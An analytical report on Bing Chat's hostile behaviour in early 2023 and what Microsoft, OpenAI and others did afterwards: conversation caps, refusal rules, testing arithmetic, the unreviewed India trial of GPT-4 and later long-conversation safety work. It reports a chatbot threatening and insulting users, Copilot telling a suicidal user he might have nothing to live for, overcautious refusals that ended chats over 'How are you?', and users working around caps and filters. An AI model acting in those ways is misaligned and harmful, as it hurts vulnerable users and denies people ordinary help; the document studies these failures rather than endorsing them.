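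Time was also short. Bird said that Microsoft's leaders felt "enormous urgency" to be first to market because others might build the technology less responsibly, according to Mims (2023), in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*. Arvind Narayanan told NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every kind of interaction may take so long that competitors undercut it, though he also thought Microsoft had botched the release. The strength of this excuse depends on how much more testing Microsoft would have needed to find the fault.

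### How many conversations would it have taken?

When Microsoft introduced the conversation cap, it reported that about 1 percent of chat conversations had 50 or more messages. At that rate, a tester who read a random sample of 300 ordinary conversations would find three that long on average, and would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding none.

Now assume that one long conversation in ten goes wrong and that short ones never do. A random conversation then has a chance of 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, of being a failure. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs

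1 − 0.999ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which gives about 3,000 conversations. A tester who holds only long conversations needs 1 − 0.9ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives 29. The sample of 300 random conversations would have shown a failure only about a quarter of the time.

The failure rate of one in ten is invented for the example, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Long conversations that go wrong (assumed) | Random conversations needed | Long conversations needed |
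|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 3,000 | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | about 15,000 | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | about 30,000 | 299 |

Choosing long conversations reduces the work about a hundredfold in every row. Roose sent 61 messages in two hours. At his pace, one person could hold 29 conversations of 50 user messages each in under 50 hours, little more than a week's work. The 299 conversations in the last row would take a dozen testers about a week, though a simulated user could hold them faster.

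Microsoft's warning, however, was about sessions of 15 or more questions, or 15 turns, not 50 messages. Fifty messages make 25 turns if the chatbot's replies are counted, and 50 turns if only the user's messages are. Either way, more than 1 percent of conversations probably reached 15 questions. The share cannot have been much above 10 percent, because Microsoft's spokesman said that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. If it was 10 percent, and one in ten of those conversations went wrong, about 300 random conversations would be enough.

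The figures on conversation length come from the preview, so Microsoft may not have had them before the launch. But testers could have held long conversations without those figures. They would also have had to be rude, since 29 long, courteous conversations about holiday plans might have shown nothing.

### When is one chatbot's failure evidence about another?

Bing Chat's failure in February 2023 was evidence about another developer's chatbot only to the extent that the two might share a cause. A developer might have put the chance of a similar fault in its own chatbot at 10 percent. If Bing Chat's failure was three times as likely when the developer's chatbot had the fault as when it did not, that estimate should rise to 25 percent. If the cause was a mistake in Microsoft's own software, such as the faulty speaker labels Parakhin described, the failure was equally likely either way and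 the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

The most obvious reason to worry is a shared base model, meaning the model as it exists before a company trains it to act as a chatbot. In February ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a predecessor of GPT-4, the model in Bing Chat. Paying subscribers could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT from mid-March, so OpenAI then had a chatbot built from the same base model as Microsoft's. This reason did not apply to Google, whose Bard used its own LaMDA model, or to Anthropic, which had trained the model behind Claude.

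Sharing a base model would have mattered less if the trouble came from the training that followed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both used RLHF, and Anthropic had also used a method in which a model judges replies against written principles. If Bing Chat misbehaved because it lacked such training, as Branwen guessed, its failure was weak evidence about either company's chatbot. Google had fine-tuned LaMDA on dialogues that people had rated, and whether that offered the same protection would have been harder to tell. All three companies' chatbots could draw on fiction about jealous lovers and rebellious machines.

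Bard was the product most like Bing Chat. It came from a search company and was meant to draw on current information from the web, so it could in principle retrieve alarming articles about itself. ChatGPT and Claude had no live search in February, but they took their earlier replies in a conversation as input, so one bad reply could still make another more likely.

The hardest thing for an outsider to judge would have been whether another company had the same gap in its testing. Google and OpenAI gave similar reasons for releasing early. Tulsee Doshi, who led responsible AI products at Google Research, told Mims that releasing Bard was an opportunity to get feedback directly from users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was critical to show people these tools early, "while still somewhat broken". A company that relies on users to find faults has less reason to look for them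 before release, but neither remark shows that Google or OpenAI had neglected to test long conversations.

ChatGPT had also been in public use for ten weeks when Bing Chat launched, while Bard and Claude had not had comparable use. If ChatGPT had been as quick to threaten people as Bing Chat, its users would very probably have noticed. This was reassuring about GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, but much less so about GPT-4, which OpenAI had yet to offer there. On these grounds, Google had the most reason to be concerned in February, and OpenAI had more reason in March than before.

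None of these companies had to rely on the comparison, though, because each could hold the 29 long conversations with its own chatbot. Bing Chat's failure was probably more useful to them for deciding what to test than for predicting the result.

### What a published test needs to include

In April 2023, Microsoft wrote that it was expanding its measurements as the preview revealed new issues, and it listed drift in long sessions among the things it had learned from the preview. We can reasonably infer that these measurements came to include long, hostile conversations, but Microsoft did not say so explicitly, so its tests of long conversations are close to a documented response but not quite one. Other companies could have started testing long conversations because of complaints about their own chatbots, so their tests are inferred responses unless they mention Bing Chat.

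In February 2023, no outside rule set how much testing was enough. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Mims that new drugs and new forms of transport must meet standards before they reach the public, but that AI had no such standards. Developers now often describe their safety tests in a system card, a document published alongside a new model. Even an excellent score in a system card can be no help in predicting a failure like Bing Chat's.

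The invented chatbot in the earlier example has a one in a hundred chance of giving a hostile reply, which rises to one in two after its first hostile reply. In a test of opening replies, 99 percent would be acceptable, but across many 60-turn sessions, about 13 percent of all replies would be hostile.

To make a test of many turns informative, the card therefore has to give the number of turns and the share of whole conversations that went wrong, since a rate per reply can hide a few disastrous sessions. It should also describe how the simulated users behaved and whether the scoring counted insults, threats and unwanted declarations of love. The number of conversations matters even when all of them went well, because if one long conversation in a hundred goes wrong, a developer that runs only 29 has about a 75 percent chance of seeing no failures.

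## Does limiting the length of conversations work?

The conversation cap that Microsoft introduced on 17 February 2023 probably made hostile replies much rarer within days, but it was a stopgap. A cap cuts arguments short without doing much to prevent them from starting, and it hinders anyone with a long task. Microsoft gradually relaxed the cap over the following year while it worked on the chatbot itself. Long conversations remain a weak point for chatbots, and in 2025 and 2026 OpenAI tried to make its safeguards work throughout long conversations instead of keeping conversations short.

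### What a cap does

When a session reached its turn limit, Bing Chat prompted the user to start a new topic by clicking a broom icon. This removed everything the user and the chatbot had written from the context window. The system prompt stayed and new searches could add their results, but the chatbot no longer had earlier insults or declarations of love to continue. In April 2023 Microsoft described the limit as a remedy for "conversational drift", which is close to what researchers now call persona drift.

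The invented chatbot from the earlier sections, with its hostility rate of one reply in a hundred before a first outburst and one in two after it, gives a rough idea of how much a cap can do. Reply number k is therefore hostile with probability 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹. Adding this up over a session of n turns gives an average of

0.5n − 49(1 − 0.99ⁿ)

hostile replies. Someone who sends 60 messages in a single session would get about 7.8 of them. If a cap splits the same 60 messages into ten sessions of six, the average falls to about 1.3.

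The chance of getting at least one hostile reply stays at about 45 percent with or without the cap, because a calm conversation carries the same small risk at every turn. A real cap would also prevent some outbursts if the confusion that Microsoft described made a first outburst more likely as a conversation grew longer.

### How Microsoft raised its limits

Microsoft began relaxing the cap after four days. Its executives announced most of the later increases on Twitter.

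| Date | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February 2023 | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February 2023 | 6 | 100 |
| 7 March 2023 | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March 2023 | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March 2023 | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March 2023 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June 2023 | 30 | 300 |
| 16 January 2024 | 30, apparently | No limit |
| 2 April 2024, licensed business customers only | No limit | No limit |

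Microsoft explained the first increase in *The new Bing and Edge*, which said that only "a handful of cases" had prompted the cap, that many users had since asked for longer chats back, and that the company intended to restore them responsibly. Three days later, Mikhail Parakhin announced the rise to 100 turns a day. Ordinary Bing searches stopped counting towards people's chat allowance, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023).

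Microsoft raised the limit on turns per session quickly in March. Endicott reported in *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* that the limit had already reached eight when it dropped to six by mistake, and that Parakhin apologised and restored it. Yusuf Mehdi then announced a limit of ten and said that "steady progress with quality of experience" had given Microsoft the confidence to go further. Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) noted that he gave no specifics.

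OnMSFT reported the increase to 15 turns per conversation on 13 March, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) dated the increase to 20 turns as 25 March. The cap was then above 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft said the trouble started. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported the last general increase, to 30 turns, on 1 June.

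The end of the caps is harder to date. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024) reported that the free chatbot, by then called Copilot, no longer had a daily limit, but it did not make fully clear whether the other limit, of 30, applied to turns or to images. In February 2024 Microsoft's *The basics of Copilot in Bing* (2024) still presented the turn limit as a remedy for drift, in almost the same words as the year before. Within two months Microsoft removed both limits for business customers who paid for Copilot for Microsoft 365 and gave them priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. It promised faster and more comprehensive responses but did not say why drift was no longer a concern.

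It is unclear when the session limit ended for everyone else. About two years after the launch, Microsoft's *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice* invited all users to have "an extended conversation" with Copilot.

### The other changes of those weeks

Within days of the cap, Bing Chat also stopped talking about itself. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*, found that it declined technical questions about how it worked or what rules it followed, which it would have answered a week earlier. Its stock reply began, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* listed "Who is Sydney?" and even "How are you?" among the questions that set off this reply.

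The new rule was so crude that it blocked questions Bing Chat itself suggested. After a reporter thanked the chatbot for being so cheerful, one of the clickable suggestions was "How do you feel about being a search engine?" Clicking it ended the chat, according to ITPro Today's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About 'Feelings'*.

Microsoft then made two repairs to the underlying system. Parakhin announced the new tagging system on 24 February, and on 28 February Microsoft released a new version of the system prompt, which he called v96. He said it would change the chatbot's tone of voice and relax some of its constraints.

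In early March Microsoft let users choose between three tones. "Precise" gave short answers close to the search results, "Creative" gave longer, more descriptive answers, and "Balanced" fell between the two. Microsoft also added a counter with a traffic light under each reply, because users had found it hard to tell when their session was about to end. In the same release notes, it reported a fix for behaviours that had made replies seem "defensive or adversarial", but it did not explain what it had changed.

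By April Microsoft was working to undo some of its own caution. Parakhin used "disengagement" to mean Bing Chat ending a conversation for no obvious reason, as Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reported. Version 98 of the prompt began rolling out on 5 April, and Neowin (2023) reported that it was meant to reduce both needless refusals and disengagements. On 25 April Parakhin said that another update had cut the worst category of disengagement, which he did not name, to less than a third of its previous level. Windows Central's *Bing Chat will now make sure to give content creators credit* described disengagement in general as frustrating for many users.

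### Which change made the difference?

Hostile replies seem to have become rarer quickly. Ars Technica's *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* (2023) reported that within about two days Microsoft had greatly reduced the chatbot's ability to threaten users or declare its love for them. Microsoft was still giving more people access, which should have produced more alarming screenshots if the rate of hostile replies had stayed the same, but no new conversation became as famous as those of the first ten days.

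This evidence is weaker than it looks, because journalists may have lost interest in a story they had already told, and many of the people who had gone looking for Sydney may have stopped. Microsoft could have measured the change properly with its simulated conversations, but it does not appear to have published rates of hostile replies before and after the cap. The improvement it quantified was in disengagement, a problem that its own restrictions had helped create.

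Even with good figures, the cap would be hard to separate from the refusals, because they arrived almost together. The best-known conversations suggest that each would have stopped different things:

- A limit of five turns would have ended Roose's session long before the shadow self or the declaration of love came up. The refusals might have ended it sooner still, because he opened by asking about the code name and the rules.
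- The cap would have cut off the ultimatum at the end of the *Avatar* quarrel, but it might not have prevented the earlier claim that the year was 2022. The ban on discussing itself would not have helped at first, because the user was asking about a film.
- No cap can prevent a threat in the first reply, like the one von Hagen received. A chatbot that declined to discuss its rules would probably have refused his question.

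The later increases in the cap are more informative. If the cap alone had been preventing hostility, much of it should have returned as sessions grew longer. In the invented example, two 30-turn sessions together contain about 4.5 hostile replies, well over half as many as one 60-turn session. But nothing on the scale of February 2023 seems to have happened when Microsoft raised the cap to 20 turns and then 30. Something other than the cap was probably limiting the hostility by then.

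Parakhin's remarks suggest that the tagging system and the new prompt made the higher limits possible. He described the tagging as a prerequisite for v96, and v96 as a prerequisite for raising the number of turns. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* also put the tagging before the higher limits. In mid-March, Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* (2023) added that Creative conversations now had a larger context window, which would let the model read more of the earlier text and allow longer conversations. Microsoft probably would not have made this change if it had thought length was the whole problem.

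The cap and the refusals probably accounted for most of the improvement in the first week, while better labels, a new prompt and Microsoft's filters contributed more from March onwards. How much each contributed is a guess. Microsoft could have found out by giving some users the new prompt without the cap, but if it ran such a test, it does not seem to have released the results.

### Hostility that a cap cannot stop

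A year later, Copilot again gave users unacceptable responses. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who said they had post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot not to use emojis because these would cause them extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologised, and then did it three more times. It then said that it didn't "care if you live or die".

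Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should end his life. It first told him that he had a lot to live for. Later in the same reply, it suggested that he might have nothing to live for and ended with a devil emoji.

Microsoft said that users had deliberately crafted these prompts to get around its safety systems, and that it had strengthened its filters. Fraser denied having done anything "sneaky or tricky", and the question that Davalos and Bass quote is plain. Microsoft's explanation may fit some of the other cases better, but people in distress will ask a chatbot questions like Fraser's without trying to trick it.

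A limit on turns would not have helped in Fraser's example, because a cap can only clear the context between replies. A model also builds on its own words within a reply, so a reply can go wrong in the middle and then continue in the same vein. The emoji case may have worked in a similar way. Once the text contained an assistant doing the thing that hurt the user, a cruel assistant became a more plausible character to continue. This is an inference from how such models work, and Microsoft did not confirm it.

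Users can also get around a cap. Someone who wants a hostile chatbot can start a new session and provoke it again, or paste in part of the old conversation. Microsoft later made this easier. When it raised the limit to 30 turns, it let people return to saved conversations that had reached the old limit and "pick up where you left off", according to its *Bing Preview Release Notes*. This helped people with unfinished work, but it also brought back the old text that the cap was meant to clear.

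### What the cap cost users

Microsoft justified its five-turn limit partly by saying that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns. That is plausible for searches, but much less so for writing a story or planning a trip, where a user may spend the first few turns explaining what they want and then have to explain it again after the reset.

Users complained about the cap for as long as it lasted. In May 2024, a business customer posting as Zhamatix (2024) called the message quoted in the post's title, *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, "incredibly annoying". Microsoft had said a month earlier that it was removing the limit for licensed business customers, so the change may have been slow to reach everyone. Another user on the forum thought that Microsoft was phasing out the 30-turn limit but still advised against very long chats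 because the chatbot might make things up.

Some people also missed Sydney. According to an Ars Technica headline, fans thought Microsoft had "lobotomized" the chatbot, and one Tom's Hardware reader, who got access only after the restrictions, called it "completely boring and useless". They objected to the refusals at least as much as to the cap. A polite chatbot with a 60-turn limit would still have disappointed them, but it would have served the business customer well.

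### Do newer models still get worse as conversations grow?

Language models did worse in longer conversations in 2025, at ordinary tasks as well as at staying safe. Philippe Laban and three colleagues at Microsoft Research and Salesforce Research tested ordinary tasks in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took instructions from existing benchmarks for six kinds of task, including writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents, and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn, as people often do when they are still working out what they want.

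In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models performed on average 39 percent worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. To check whether splitting the instruction had simply made it harder to understand, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces in a single message. Performance stayed at about 95 percent of the original level, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns.

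The researchers ran each task repeatedly to distinguish a model's ability from its reliability. Scores in a model's best runs fell only modestly, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details early and propose a full solution too soon. They then relied on that first attempt even after later messages contradicted it. This resembles the *Avatar* quarrel, in that an early mistake stays in the context and shapes what follows.

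A reset helps with this fault, and the researchers advised users whose conversation had gone wrong to start a new one with all their requirements in the first message. A cap forces users to start again but doesn't make them restate their requirements. It would also be a poor fix because the models did worse even in two-turn conversations, well within Microsoft's strictest limit. The study measured accuracy, not hostility, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so the 39 percent is not a current figure.

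OpenAI made the plainest admission about safety in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published the post on 26 August. A spokesperson repeated the admission to Gizmodo the next day, in *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, after a California couple had brought a wrongful-death lawsuit accusing ChatGPT of helping their 16-year-old son to kill himself.

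The danger OpenAI described is nearly the reverse of Sydney's behaviour. Bing Chat turned against its users, whereas OpenAI was concerned about a chatbot becoming too willing to go along with them. Both faults get worse as the conversation grows, but a tester who looked only for insults would miss the second. OpenAI presented the weakness as something it had learned about over time and did not connect it with Bing Chat, so any link between the two is inferred from their similarity.

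OpenAI did not respond with a hard limit on conversation length like those Microsoft had put on Bing Chat and Google on its early Bard. Instead, ChatGPT suggested a break during very long sessions, and OpenAI said it was strengthening the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's follow-up, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The Decoder later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 percent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. How good that is depends on whether OpenAI counted replies or whole conversations. If 95 percent of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 such replies would have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one failure, compared with 5 percent if OpenAI counted whole conversations.

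### Letting the chatbot end the conversation

Anthropic took a different approach that month. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (15 August 2025) announced that two of the company's Claude models could now end a chat in extreme cases of persistent abuse. Anthropic said it had developed the feature mainly because of its research on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral concern, about which it remained highly uncertain. It said the feature was also relevant to alignment and safeguards. Because Anthropic's stated reason differs so much from Microsoft's, there is little ground for treating the feature as a response to Bing Chat.

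The two features also end conversations for different reasons. Bing Chat in February 2023 could end a conversation because someone asked how it was. Claude is supposed to end one only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after the user has kept requesting harmful material despite several refusals. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation and failed. This suggests that the threshold is high, although a single attempt is weak evidence.

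When Claude ends a chat, the user can open a new one immediately, so the feature will not stop a determined person any more than a cap would. Users can also edit and resend an earlier message, according to *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*. This returns the conversation to a point before it went wrong and keeps the useful part, which Microsoft's broom icon could not do.

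### Carrying a warning into the next chat

Clearing the context makes it harder to notice risks that are visible only when messages are read together. For instance, a question about a medicine may look harmless in a new chat if the model cannot see that the same person talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a system that writes short notes about such earlier warning signs, keeps them for a limited time and gives them to the model only when a serious safety concern makes them relevant.

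OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice signs of danger that build up within one conversation. In its internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases involving harm to others. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent safe responses or from 40 to 60 percent. OpenAI deliberately tested difficult cases, so failures should be much less common in ordinary use.

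In tests across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39 percent in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in those involving harm to others. The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to someone in a new chat because of something they never said. Microsoft's cap avoided this problem because new chats carried over nothing from earlier ones.

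## What did OpenAI do, as Microsoft's supplier and competitor?

OpenAI supplied the model behind Bing Chat and reportedly warned Microsoft against releasing it so soon. OpenAI said almost nothing publicly about the chatbot's behaviour, and it does not appear to have linked any change in its own products to the episode. The consequences were clearer inside OpenAI, where the directors lost trust in Sam Altman, the chief executive, partly because Microsoft had tried an early GPT-4 on users in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed the trial.

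### A supplier with a rival product

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, hosted its models on the Azure cloud service and sold access to them, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI also ran ChatGPT, which competed with Bing Chat for users. It had also reportedly approached other search engines about licensing its technology, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*.

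The arrangement caused friction before Bing Chat launched. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice that it would open ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, when Microsoft was beginning to build OpenAI's models into Bing. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would upstage the new Bing. Others argued that lessons from how people used ChatGPT could improve Bing.

OpenAI's double role makes its conduct harder to interpret. Microsoft had some reason to discount a warning from OpenAI, because delaying Bing would have left ChatGPT with less competition. OpenAI also had good reason not to criticise a major investor in public, so its silence about Sydney is weak evidence of what its staff thought.

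### The reported warnings

The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 June 2023 that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing and had warned about releasing a chatbot too early on an unreleased version of the model. Microsoft went ahead despite hearing that it might take time to reduce the "inaccurate and strange responses", according to the Journal, as quoted in an agency story in Lokmat Times (2023).

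Several outlets repeated the story, but they were all summarising the Journal, so they don't independently confirm it. The summaries by TheWrap, Business Standard and the agency don't name the person who gave the warning or quote a document, so the claim seems to rest on unnamed people. A Microsoft spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied it, telling TheWrap that the company "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation". OpenAI did not immediately respond.

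The report is still plausible, because OpenAI was still fine-tuning GPT-4 and would have known how an unfinished copy behaved. But by June 2023 anyone at OpenAI also had an interest in saying that the company had seen the trouble coming, and people can easily remember a vague worry as a precise prediction. TheWrap wrote that the release led to "exactly what OpenAI predicted". That goes further than the Journal, which described a warning about strange responses, not one that the chatbot would threaten people or tell a reporter to leave his wife.

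If the report is right, it is further evidence against Kevin Scott's claim that such faults were impossible to discover in the lab, because OpenAI had apparently seen enough of them to object. It would also be unclear why OpenAI did no more than object, since it had a formal say in whether new models were ready for release.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had a say through the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a document for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning use in a further product. Reviewers were also supposed to check what abilities the model turned out to have. Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021 and named GPT-4 among the models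 that had gone through them.

A trial of an unreleased GPT-4 inside Bing seems like something such a review should cover. But Microsoft's description does not specify whether a limited test counts as a deployment, and a company in a hurry could easily have decided that it did not.

### Who approved the Indian trial?

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, and other current and former employees accused the company of recklessness. Roose (2024) reported his account in The New York Times. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had heard from others that Microsoft did not get the joint safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop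 a wider release.

Frank Shaw of Microsoft at first denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. The NZ Herald's republished version of the article contains only this denial.

After publication, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw said that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. "Flight" is Microsoft's term for a trial with a limited group of users. Shaw also said that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

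The Times wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations. Shaw's second statement confirms the two most important ones, that Microsoft used the model and that no review came first. It does not address the claim that the board heard about the strange behaviour and let the launch go ahead. Kokotajlo is the only source for that claim, and he was partly passing on what colleagues had told him.

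Shaw's statement, as Roose quotes it, does not include the date of the later approval, and the timing matters. If the reviewers approved the trial before the launch on 7 February 2023, and if Kokotajlo is right about how they learned of it, they let it continue knowing that Bing had behaved oddly. If they approved it after the launch, the approval would have been little more than a formality.

Microsoft's reversal also showed that its first public explanation, in February 2023, was incomplete. The company had described the Sydney tested in India as a feature based on "earlier models", but an early GPT-4 had produced some of the replies. Shaw said Microsoft learned this "after more research", so it may have kept poor records of its own trial. It may also have been deliberately evasive, though Shaw's quick correction is some evidence against that.

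Even so, it remains unknown whether Deepa Gupta, the user whose complaint of November 2022 later became famous, was talking to GPT-4. Suppose that the flight reached 5 percent of the trial's users, and that the early GPT-4 was ten times as likely as the older model to provoke a complaint like hers. The chance that such a complaint came from GPT-4 would then be

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34,

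or about one in three. Both inputs are invented, and Shaw's phrase "mixed in" might mean that many users got occasional replies from GPT-4. Kokotajlo's account makes the connection somewhat likelier, because in his telling the strange replies were what alerted the board to the test.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors, who were separate from the joint safety board, removed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days. The directors said at the time only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and they did not mention India.

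The journalist Keach Hagey later reported the link to India in a book about OpenAI that draws on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises an excerpt. In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

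Both incidents concerned the same review process, and both would have worried the directors because they could not watch every release and depended on the chief executive to tell them which ones had passed review. It is unclear from the summary when Altman learned of the Indian trial. If he found out late, his failure to report it was less serious than the claim about the three enhancements.

India was one of the directors' many grievances. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, Silicon UK reported. They were also surprised to discover that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million. In May 2026, the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI saw a recorded deposition by Tasha McCauley, another former director. She described "buckets of concerns" that included lies and resistance to oversight,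 according to Piedmont Exedra. Its report does not mention India. Ilya Sutskever, who had also voted to remove Altman, testified that he had been considering his concerns for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Most of these accounts come from people who wanted Altman gone, or from a trial in which Musk's lawyers were trying to discredit him, but they agree that the dispute was about honesty and oversight. They do not show that OpenAI's directors fired Altman over Sydney. The directors cared about India because Altman had not told them of a missed review, and they might have objected just as much if the chatbot had been polite.

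Drawing on their experience, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in 2024 that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, Fortune (2024) reported. The Indian trial is a good example, since the two companies had written their own review process and one of them then ran the test without following it.

### What OpenAI said in February and March 2023

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) appeared on 16 February, the same day as Roose's transcript, but the date alone is not enough to count it as even an inferred response to Bing Chat. It mentions neither Bing nor Microsoft. OpenAI was answering complaints from ChatGPT users about replies they considered politically biased or offensive. It shared part of the guidelines it gave to the people who rate ChatGPT's replies, choosing the part about political and controversial topics. It also promised clearer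 instructions on bias, more freedom for users to customise ChatGPT and more public input into the rules. A post with guidelines attached probably took more than a day or two to prepare, and nothing in it would have helped with a chatbot that became hostile to a user over a cinema listing.

In its post, OpenAI used "fine-tune" for a process in which reviewers rate a model's possible replies, so the fact that Sarah Bird didn't mention RLHF is even weaker evidence that Microsoft had skipped it for Bing Chat. OpenAI also warned that week that too much customisation could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs", which is close to the opposite of a chatbot that calls its users delusional.

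Altman came closer to the subject in the Twitter thread that included his "somewhat broken" remark, which Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported alongside Microsoft's first changes to the conversation cap. He defended releasing such tools early because developers needed "sufficient input and repeated efforts to get it right", and added that the world was potentially not far from scary tools. The words quoted from the thread do not name Bing and fit ChatGPT's errors just as well, though readers that week would naturally have thought of Bing. If Altman had Sydney in mind, he was treating it as an expected drawback of early release.

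Some of his staff disliked the practice. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, told Roose he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards.

On 24 February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that as its systems got closer to AGI, it was "becoming increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models". It also wrote that ideas which seem right in theory often play out "more strangely than expected in practice", and used this to argue for releasing weaker systems first, so that nobody has to get a powerful one right at the first attempt. Both remarks would fit a reaction to Sydney, but the essay's main text does not mention Bing or Microsoft.

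Bing Chat can support either side of that argument. The public found the fault while the chatbot could do little more than talk, and Microsoft reduced it within days, which is how gradual release is supposed to work. But the Bing team apparently learned nothing from the even earlier release in India, because it missed the complaints. The essay also called for independent audits before new systems are released. By then, GPT-4 had already reached users in India without even a review by the companies themselves.

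OpenAI published the last document in this series, the *GPT-4 System Card*, when it announced the model on 14 March. It had asked outside experts to test the model in areas where judging the danger takes specialist knowledge. They found, for example, that GPT-4 could help with some steps of a cyberattack, such as tricking people into giving up information, and that without safeguards it gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities.

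The experts concluded that GPT-4 could be used to try to identify private individuals when it had access to outside data. Bing Chat had done something similar to Marvin von Hagen when it searched for his name and used what it found to threaten him. But the card describes a person using the model against somebody else, whereas Bing Chat threatened its own user. OpenAI attributed the finding to its experts' tests, so the finding can be explained without Bing Chat.

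In any case, a system card for GPT-4 could not have settled whether Bing Chat was safe, because Microsoft had added its own system prompt, live search results and perhaps a deliberately edgy personality. A supplier can test its model, but only a test of the finished product would show how those additions change the model's behavior. This is the best argument for a joint review like the one Microsoft skipped in India.

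### The Model Spec

OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a long set of rules for how its models should behave, in May 2024, and it has revised the document several times since. It looks like a descendant of the reviewer guidelines that OpenAI had shared in part in February 2023. Several of the rules, as they stood after the revisions of 2025, would cover what Bing Chat did:

- **Hostility.** The model should not harass or abuse anyone unprompted. It may insult users who ask for it, as in a comic roast. The *Avatar* quarrel would break this rule.
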